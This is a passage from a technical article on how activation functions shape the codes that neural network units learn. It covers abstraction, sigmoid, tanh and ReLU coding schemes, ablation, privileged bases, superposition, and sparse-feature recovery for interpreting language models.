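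dλ/dt = 2γ λ λₓ λ_y/(1 + γλ)²

where λₓ and λ_y are the strengths of the same part in the inputs and targets, and 1/γ is the penalty on squared readout weights. Growth is exponential while λ is small. When λ is large, the right-hand side is approximately 2λₓλ_y/(γλ), so λ² grows in proportion to λₓλ_y. Comparing the interaction with shape gives the final ratio

ν = √(νₓν_y)

where νₓ and ν_y are the same ratios for the inputs and targets. Four equidistant inputs have νₓ = 1. If ν_y = 0.25, then ν = 0.5 and α = ⅓. If the network has to report shape and color separately, the targets contain no interaction and α reaches 1. For linear units, input and target geometry therefore contribute equally.

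Abstraction can take a very long time to reach its final value. If the initial weights are tiny and νₓν_y is below 1, shape becomes strong while the interaction is still negligible. Abstraction then rises close to 1 and stays there until the interaction grows. In small convolutional networks trained on images of colored shapes, larger initial weights gave a lower peak in abstraction, as predicted.

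With several hidden layers, ν changes by the same factor at each layer, much as class structure grows by a constant factor per layer in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's linear networks. Depth brings the last layer closer to the targets. In the example with νₓ = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, using four hidden layers instead of one raises α in the last layer from 0.33 to 0.50.

### What the nonlinearity adds

For nonlinear units, Yang and colleagues consider one infinitely wide hidden layer and assume that the preactivations follow a single Gaussian distribution across units. This assumption rules out separate groups of units and outliers, so their theory predicts the overlaps between classes but not the coding scheme.

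They prove that, if the preactivations have a positive α, neither erf(βz) nor ReLU can increase it in the activations. The two functions can differ in how much they reduce it, however. Suppose the preactivations contain equally strong shape and color parts, no interaction and no variation within classes, so that α = 1. Their overlap is 1 for a class with itself, 0 for two classes that share one property and −1 for two that share none. ReLU changes these values to 0.5, 0.16 and 0. The inner product of the shape vectors u_red and u_blue is then 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, and each has a squared length of 2 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.68, so α falls to about 0.47. With erf, α stays at 1 because opposite preactivations produce opposite activations, which makes u_red and u_blue identical.

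The activation function also changes the learned preactivations. They are close to the linear prediction with erf, but depend more on the inputs and less on the targets with ReLU. If shape and color are equally strong and the targets contain no interaction, a linear network reaches α = 1 for any νₓ, but a ReLU network reaches it only if νₓ is at most 1. As νₓ grows beyond 1, the ReLU network's α falls towards −1. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative preactivations by a factor ω instead of setting them to zero, raises the limit on νₓ to 1 + 4ω/(1 − ω)², or 9 for ω = ½.

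This theory reproduces the difference that Alleman and colleagues observed, but may not fully explain it. The proof for erf applies to small β, where the units are nearly linear, although numerical solutions for β = 1 look similar. A clipped ReLU behaves like tanh even though it is not linear around zero, which suggests that saturation contributes to the difference.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the GELU function in one block of Gemma 4, a trained language model, with the identity. Abstraction increased for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, such as English versus Spanish. Linear classifiers generalized at least as well as before for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. Like removing ReLU from a trained image classifier, this test does not show what the model would have learned without the nonlinearity.

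### Category and context in sigmoidal networks

*Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* compares activation functions within one family. The model has one hidden layer of sigmoidal units and one output, and learns by gradient descent. The simpler task has 20 orthogonal stimuli, half in category A and half in B, and resembles the binary toy task. The researchers varied the threshold and steepness of the sigmoidal function, the learning rates and the number of stimuli.

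In every network that learned the task, single units became more selective for category on average, but the way their responses changed varied between networks. When the activation function had a low threshold and a shallow slope, a unit that increased its response to category A tended to decrease its response to category B. With a high threshold and a steep slope, a unit's responses to A and B tended to change in the same direction, and most units responded more strongly to the same category. Using more stimuli, or a readout that learned faster than the input weights, also favored changes in opposite directions.

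In both patterns, learning changes unit i's response to a stimulus by approximately c dᵢ, where c depends only on the category and dᵢ only on the unit. If c is 2 for A and −2 for B, the response of a unit with dᵢ = 0.1 changes by 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. If c is 3 for A and 1 for B, the same unit's response changes by 0.3 and 0.1. The values dᵢ closely follow the initial readout weights, so the units with the strongest connections to the output before training become the most selective.

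In the formula, the random initial readout weights give every unit a different dᵢ, so the units do not form the large, separate groups that van Meegen and Sompolinsky found in sigmoidal layers. A sigmoidal activation function therefore does not guarantee a redundant code. The training regime probably explains why the results differ, because the analysis assumes many more units than stimuli and small weight changes, as in lazy training.

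In a second task, the context could reverse a stimulus's category. The 8 stimuli and 8 context cues gave 64 inputs, and the category was a generalized exclusive-or of stimulus and context. Units also became selective for context, although the network didn't have to output it. Some strongly selective units responded to category alone and others to both category and context. Units that responded to context alone appeared only when the researchers added a second output for context. The required outputs can thus determine which variables single units encode.

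### Choosing what to ignore in recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies its activation function repeatedly to its own activity. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained recurrent networks of 100 units with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh functions. For each function, they trained 100 networks under Dale's law, which requires every unit to be either excitatory or inhibitory, and 100 without this constraint. They used the same tasks and loss function throughout and compared the 50 best networks of each type, which performed similarly well.

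The main task presents evidence about motion and color, and a context cue indicates which should determine a choice between left and right. Tolmachev and Engel measured distances between networks based on how their activity evolved and what their units responded to. On two-dimensional maps of these distances, the tanh networks formed clusters clearly separate from the ReLU and sigmoid networks. Some differences in activity and selectivity were present before training, but training amplified them.

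The plots of single-unit responses do not match the three-scheme theory in any simple way. ReLU and sigmoid units spread continuously along the arms of a cross, whereas most tanh units lay in one large cluster, with a few far away. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's experiments, the ReLU networks had a few outliers instead. The comparison is rough because the plots pool units from 30 networks, leave out the less active half and show only two dimensions.

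To find out how the networks ignored the irrelevant stimulus, Tolmachev and Engel fitted small circuits to the activity of the ten best networks of each type. In the ReLU and sigmoid circuits, the context cue inhibited the nodes that received the irrelevant stimulus. In the tanh circuits, the cue pushed these nodes to the upper end of the activation function and those that received the relevant stimulus to the lower end.

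For example, suppose the relevant node starts at a preactivation of −2 and the irrelevant node at 2. Their activities of −0.96 and 0.96 cancel at the output. A stimulus that adds 2 to both preactivations raises the relevant node's activity by 0.96 but the irrelevant node's by only 0.04.

This suggests that tanh networks should ignore even very strong irrelevant stimuli, whereas a strong enough stimulus should overcome the inhibition in ReLU and sigmoid networks. Simulations with stimuli stronger than any in training confirmed both predictions, so networks that performed equally well on the training task behaved differently outside it.

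Tanh networks were also the most distinctive in two other tasks, comparing a number with a threshold and remembering a number. But the similarity between sigmoid and ReLU networks depended on the task. According to Tolmachev and Engel, sigmoid networks in these two tasks often differed from ReLU networks as much as from tanh networks. Dale's law had a smaller effect than the activation function.

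### Many tasks in one recurrent network

Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks and found that the units formed clusters (*Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, 2019). According to Tolmachev and Engel's summary of this and related work, ReLU networks developed groups of units for particular subsets of tasks, while tanh units responded more broadly and formed noticeably fewer groups. Removing a group impaired specific tasks.

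*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) repeated the comparison with 11 of these tasks, using tanh and softplus (a smooth approximation of ReLU). It examined two tasks that share no computation. One is to respond opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to judge which of two stimuli is stronger. The paper measured specialization by how much each unit's activity varied in the two tasks, and found that 74% of the softplus units specialized in one task, compared with 30% of the tanh units.

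Saha and colleagues then silenced parts of the activity to see whether they could impair each task without affecting the other. They first silenced sets of units, then sets of directions found by rotating the activity or applying a more general linear transformation. Higher scores in the table mean a more selective effect.

| What they silenced | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by their activity in the two tasks | 0.59 | 0.00 |
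| Directions found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An automated search for better sets of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The tanh network still separates the two tasks, but along directions that mix many units. The activation function mainly affects whether this separation lines up with single units.

The softplus result agrees with the three-scheme theory that rectified units tend to take on distinct roles, but in the theory's sparse code only a few units would do so, not 74%. Ordinary training may explain part of the difference, since van Meegen and Sompolinsky's ReLU networks also had less sparse codes when trained without noise. The recurrent networks also have to coordinate many tasks over time, which the theory does not cover.

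### Why tanh and the sigmoidal function can lead to different codes

Tanh is a sigmoidal curve stretched to twice its height and shifted down, so we might expect it to produce the same redundant codes. The shift does not matter for abstraction, because it adds the same constant to every activation vector, and this constant cancels when we subtract one class average from another.

The choice between tanh and sigmoidal units affects the codes. Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's input and readout weights leaves the network's output unchanged, because −a tanh(−z) = a tanh(z). No target can therefore favor a unit that responds positively to the first of three classes and negatively to the others over one with the opposite responses. In a sigmoidal layer, the same reversal turns the code 1-0-0 into 0-1-1 and shifts the outputs, so the target for the incorrect classes can favor one code over the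 other.

The shift may also explain why the sigmoid networks did not use the tanh solution to the motion-and-color task. That solution uses negative activity in the relevant nodes to cancel positive activity in the irrelevant ones. Sigmoid activity is never negative, and Tolmachev and Engel did not allow negative output weights, so a fully active irrelevant node would have produced a response before the stimulus appeared.

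## What each code means for reading features from units

Researchers often inspect a network's hidden units one at a time to find out what it has learned. They check which inputs activate a unit, then switch it off and see what changes. How much they learn from either step depends on the coding scheme.

### What one unit reveals about the class

A unit in a linear layer responds to a mixture of all the classes. The unit from the earlier example has class averages of 1.41, −1.0 and 0.2, with a spread of about 1 within each class. An activation of −2 fairly clearly indicates the second class, but an activation of 0.8 fits the first and third equally well. Other units mix the classes in different proportions, so a few units together are far more informative than one. With 20 random units, the distance between the averages for the first two classes is typically about eight times the spread. But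 a description of one unit doesn't apply to the next, and in a network sampled from the posterior it soon becomes inaccurate because the codes drift.

In a sigmoidal layer, an active unit with code 1-1-0 rules out the third class but doesn't distinguish between the first two. Adding a unit with code 1-0-1, which is active for only the first of these, identifies the class if both units respond clearly. A description of one unit also applies to the others with the same code, so a small random sample of units covers most of the layer. The sample is more likely to miss codes that few units share. To have a 95% chance of finding a code that 5% of the units share, one has to inspect 59 units.

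ReLU outliers are the easiest units to read, since each one responded to a single class in the three-class experiments. But a random sample of 20 units from the 500-unit toy network has only a 12% chance of including any of the three outliers. An investigator who missed them would probably conclude that the layer hardly represents the classes. Ranking the units by how much they contribute to the outputs is a better way to find the outliers.

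### What removing a unit does

Each output is a sum over the units of the last hidden layer, so setting unit i's activation to zero changes output r by exactly

Δfᵣ(x) = −aᵢᵣ φ(zᵢ(x))/N

In the linear toy network with 500 units and targets of 1 and 0, the average unit contributes 1/500, or 0.002, to the output for the correct class, and the strongest unit contributes about 0.02. Removing a random half of the layer would lower that output to about 0.5 and leave the others near zero, so the correct class would still have the highest output.

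In the idealized sigmoidal layer from earlier, a third of the units have each of the codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1. A unit's readout weight for each of its two classes is 1.5, so removing one of 500 units changes an output by only 0.003. If the whole 1-1-0 group is removed, inputs of the first class activate only the 1-0-1 group, which contributes equally to the outputs for the first and third classes, so those outputs tie. Inputs of the second class likewise produce a tie between the second and third classes. Inputs of the third class never activated the missing group, so their outputs stay the same.

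In the ReLU toy network, removing a bulk unit changes the outputs by about 0.0001. Removing the outlier unit for the largest class eliminates nearly all of the response to that class without affecting the other classes.

### Why a harmless removal proves little

As these examples show, one reason a network can work without a unit that matters is that hundreds of other units may carry the same code. This was true of the conventionally trained classifiers of Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, in which random subsets of the last hidden layer's units could replace the whole layer.

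A second reason is that investigators often measure accuracy, which registers a change only if another output becomes the highest. The result then also depends on what replaces the unit's activation. Zero is one choice. Another is mean ablation, which fixes the unit at its average over many inputs. The ReLU toy solution, with targets of 1 and −½, gives the following outputs when one outlier is missing:

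| Missing outlier | Replacement activity | Outputs for inputs of its class | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 0 | 0.06, −0.03, −0.03 | First class (correct) |
| Second class | 0 | 0.05, −0.02, −0.02 | First class (wrong) |
| Second class | 8.75, its average | −0.08, 0.22, −0.14 | Second class (correct) |

The bulk units all have the same readout weights, which slightly favor the first class whatever the input. Setting the first class's outlier to zero therefore leaves that class's accuracy perfect, while setting the second class's outlier to zero reduces that class's accuracy to zero. Both outliers serve the same function, but someone judging them by accuracy would conclude that the first is useless and the second is essential.

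Mean ablation also fails to reveal the second outlier's role, because its constant activity favors the second class on every input, but the outliers for the other two classes still outweigh it on inputs from those classes. Fixing both small-class outliers at their averages makes the two classes tie, and the errors appear.

Measuring the outputs themselves avoids most of these problems in the last layer, where the effect of removing several units is the sum of their individual effects. This isn't true in earlier layers, because each change passes through further activation functions.

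### Which classes, and which properties of the input

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky describe redundant and sparse schemes as highly interpretable in terms of a neural code because units fall into distinct groups or stand out as outliers. This claim is only about which classes activate a unit, not what in the input the unit responds to.

The toy task separates these two questions completely. An outlier with code 1-0-0 is active on 250 orthogonal inputs that share only a randomly assigned label. To respond equally to all of them and to no others, it must have input weights that point along their sum, apart from small random deviations. Its code is perfectly clear, but its weights store memorized examples and can't be explained by any property of the inputs.

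In image tasks, a unit may respond to a particular property of the image, but the class code doesn't identify that property. A unit that responds to handwritten zeros and not to ones might detect a round outline, an empty center or the amount of ink, since a zero usually takes more ink than a one. These hypotheses predict different responses when stroke thickness changes. Testing them requires inputs in which one property changes while the others stay fixed. A useful first step is to check that the code holds on new images, which it didn't in the small CIFAR-10 network. But this check can't separate the hypotheses, because a unit that only measures ink would also pass it.

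### Privileged bases

Interpreting single units requires a reason to expect them to be more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of units. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study by Elhage, Hume and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, calls a layer's basis privileged if something in the architecture makes the directions of individual units special. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, have no privileged basis because, as in a linear layer, one can mix their coordinates and adjust the following weights without changing the outputs.

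When an activation function acts on each unit separately, later weights generally can't undo a rotation of the preactivations, because the function removes different information once they are rotated. Suppose two ReLU units have preactivations of 1 and −1, and so activations of 1 and 0. If we first rotate the preactivations by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

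A privileged basis is necessary for readable units, but not sufficient. The sigmoidal toy network has a privileged basis, but most of its units respond to two classes.

In a transformer language model, each MLP (multilayer perceptron) block has one wide hidden layer with an activation function, followed by a linear map to the block's output. The hidden activations have a privileged basis, but the block's outputs do not.

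Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested what difference this makes in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are" versus "The parent is". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how strongly each unit influenced the choice of verb. They kept the most influential units as a circuit, replaced all the others with their averages and measured the result on 40 new pairs:

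faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)]/[m(model) − m(none)]

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one, and "none" means all units are set to their averages. If m is 4 for the whole model, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0 for "none", faithfulness is 0.9.

A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed and should be close to 0. This guards against the problem with harmless removals, because the preference would remain if other units carried the same information.

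Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of comparable quality made of MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the privileged basis. Their explanation is plausible because both sets of numbers come from the same blocks of the same model, but the hidden layer also differs from the output in width.

### More features than units

Even with a privileged basis, a unit may respond to several unrelated properties of the input, which researchers call polysemanticity. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, though Elhage and colleagues found the term hard to define exactly.

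They demonstrated superposition in a model that compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The simplest case has two features and a single hidden number, h = x₁ − x₂, with b = 0. If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, then h = 0.8. The outputs before ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the second into 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. If both features are active, with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the model returns 0.3 and 0. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, both are active on only 0.25% of them. Without ReLU, the second output would be wrong every time the first feature appeared alone.

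In one experiment, the model had to store 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. A linear model kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The model with ReLU did the same when all features were active on every input. As the features became active less often, it stored more of them, first in pairs of opposite directions, as in the example above, and then in more complicated arrangements. A negative bias b helped by removing small amounts of interference.

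ReLU therefore let features share dimensions with less error. This is compatible with the toy task of van Meegen and Sompolinsky, where each ReLU outlier has a class to itself, because the two models differ. In the compression model, ReLU acts on the output and the hidden layer is linear, so its hidden units have no special status. More importantly, the toy task has 500 units for three classes, so the classes don't need to share dimensions.

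A hidden ReLU unit can also respond to several features when the layer has fewer units than features. For example, two units can represent three mutually exclusive classes with the activities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each unit responds to two classes, but the outputs h₁ − h₂, h₂ − h₁ and 0.6(h₁ + h₂) always give the correct class the highest value. Spare capacity doesn't guarantee that each unit will respond to only one feature in practice. In the regression experiment of Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, most of the active ReLU units did not align with a single cluster.

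Superposition also makes weights harder to interpret. If the directions of two features overlap by 0.3, a later unit that reads the first with a weight of 1 also reads the second with a weight of 0.3, even if the second plays no role in the computation. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, describes such weights as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than on one example.

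### Activation functions and readable units in language models

If the activation function shapes the code, one might choose it to make units easier to read. An early attempt was Anthropic's softmax linear unit of 2022, which multiplies each preactivation by its softmax weight, a share proportional to the preactivation's exponential. Two units with preactivations of 4 and 0 output about 3.9 and 0, while two units with preactivations of 2 output only 1 each. The total output is therefore larger when activity is concentrated in a single unit. Since each unit's output depends on the whole layer, the function doesn't fit the three cases that van Meegen and Sompolinsky solved.

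In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) compared ReLU more directly with GELU. They trained eight-layer language models on chess game transcripts, where the board state provides a known set of features. For each board property, they found the sixth-layer MLP unit that best detected it and scored that unit by F1, which combines precision and recall. They then averaged the scores.

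Replacing GELU with ReLU, or keeping only the strongest activations, typically raised the average score, especially in larger models, though the most extreme sparsity was not always best. Widening the layer also helped. A layer with 8,192 hidden units scored 0.53, while one with 2,048 units scored 0.45 with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The two systems had similar total parameter counts.

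The score uses the best unit for each property, so a wider layer has more chances to contain a good one even if its typical unit is no easier to read. This may also reconcile the chess result with that of Abedsoltan and colleagues. Their ReLU networks had a smaller share of specialized units than their GELU networks but a larger number, and the number matters more for a score based on the best unit.

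Yang and colleagues then built a larger model on the same principles, a mixture of experts. It replaces each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The experts use ReLU, and the routing favors those with the lowest estimated number of active units. This estimate is DΦ(μ/σ), where D is the number of units in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated mean and spread of their preactivations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = −1 and σ = 1, about 16% of the units would be active.

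The model predicted text better than GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and its units scored higher on interpretability than the features of sparse autoencoders. We can't attribute these gains to ReLU alone, because the width and the routing of the text also changed.

Activity can become easier to read without a change of activation function. Routing alone seems to have this effect. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of existing models and found that units in experts were less polysemantic than units in ordinary MLP blocks. The gap widened as the share of experts active at a time fell. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that models trained with most of their weights at zero often contain units that correspond to natural concepts, but that making the weights sparser reduces capability.

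The theory of the three coding schemes doesn't predict what happens in most current language models, because their activation functions are smooth and often gated. In Llama 3.1, a hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through SiLU (xσ(x), where σ is the logistic curve), and multiplies the result by the other. The product can be large and of either sign, and the unit has two sets of input weights.

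Gating could even change which codes weight decay favors. Splitting a ReLU unit into k weaker copies leaves the sum of squared weights the same. Now take a gated unit in the range where SiLU is nearly linear. Its contribution to the next layer is a product of three weights or weighted sums, so each of k copies must keep k^(−1/3) of every weight to preserve the total. The sum of squares then becomes

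k × k^(−2/3) = k^(1/3)

times as large. Eight copies cost twice as much as one unit, so weight decay by itself would favor concentration. This is only an illustration, and other parts of a language model's training could easily outweigh it.

### Recovering features from mixtures

When units respond to mixtures of features, one can try to separate the features afterwards. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument for this approach in *From superposition to sparse codes*, later published in Nature Machine Intelligence as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*.

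The argument starts from the assumption that hidden variables z, such as the presence of an elephant or the color pink, generate each input through some complicated function. A network turns the input into activations y. By a theorem of Reizinger and colleagues from 2024, if a classifier reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, and the data meet certain conditions, the two complicated steps together reduce to a linear map:

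y = Φz

where Φ is now a matrix. Each unit's activation is therefore a weighted sum of the underlying variables. To illustrate, Klindt and colleagues added the activations of a vision model for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. In ten further examples, the match was better than a baseline, while adding the pixels of the pictures gave no such improvement.

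A linear map with more variables than units has no unique inverse, and this is where sparsity comes in. Suppose two units represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 0.6 and 0.8 could mean that the first feature has strength 0.6 and the second 0.8, or that only the third is active, with strength 1. If features are rarely active, the second reading is more plausible. Sparse coding methods make this choice by minimizing

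|y − Θẑ|² + λ Σ |ẑⱼ|

where the columns of Θ are the estimated feature directions and ẑ holds the estimated strengths. Both readings fit exactly, but their strengths add up to 1.4 and 1, so the penalty selects the third feature.

In compressed sensing theory, if at most K of F features are active at once, and their directions are known and suitably spread out, roughly K log(F/K) units are enough to recover them with high probability. For 10,000 features with ten active at a time, that is about 69 units, up to a constant factor, compared with 10,000 for a code with one unit per feature.

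Klindt and colleagues point out several gaps in this chain. The theorem assumes as many units as features, but in superposition there are fewer units than features. In practice the directions are unknown, and finding the best sparse solution is computationally hard. Sparse autoencoders replace the search with a single step, ReLU(Wy + β), which provably falls short of the best possible recovery. Even perfect recovery would not show which features belong to the same object, because the sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same whether the triangle or the square is blue.

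There is also no direct way to check the features of a real model, so researchers judge them by how well people understand them. In one test, people must find the odd word out among words that a feature groups together. In work from 2015 that Klindt and colleagues cite, people succeeded 57% of the time with raw word-embedding coordinates and 71% after sparse coding. But embeddings like these have no privileged basis, so their coordinates are a weak baseline. The comparison doesn't show that decomposition works better than reading units that follow an activation function.

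### Decomposition or units

Whether decomposition is worth the effort depends on the code. In the linear toy network, each class corresponds to a direction across all 500 units. The average for the largest class has a length of about 27, while the scatter along any direction is about 1. A sparse method could therefore find the class directions easily, even though no single unit shows them. In a sigmoidal layer, the same method could separate the overlapping groups 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1 into three class features. In a ReLU layer with one outlier per class, it would mostly rediscover the outliers.

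The theorem is compatible with all three cases. It guarantees only that each unit is a linear mixture of the variables, which still allows each unit to follow a single variable. Whether units are readable therefore has to be tested in each network.

Researchers have usually considered single units unsuitable for analyzing language models. The 2024 paper *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* describes sparse autoencoder features as typically combining an extremely large number of units, which makes circuits of single units unmanageable. Arora and colleagues dispute this. When they estimated each unit's influence with a standard method, circuits of MLP units were somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. The difference disappeared when they used RelP, which replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations when calculating the influences. About 200 units then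 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the original model.

They also found small sets of units that carried out intermediate steps of reasoning, such as identifying a city's state before naming that state's capital. Changing the activity of these units changed the answer.

Working with the original units has a practical advantage because an autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly, leaving an error that nobody can interpret, and may split one concept into several features. But a small circuit of original units can still be hard to read. A unit that helps choose between "is" and "are" in these short sentences may respond to many unrelated things elsewhere, and the size of the circuit would not show this. The experiment also compares two descriptions of the same gated model, so it can't show whether a different activation function would have made the units easier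 to read.
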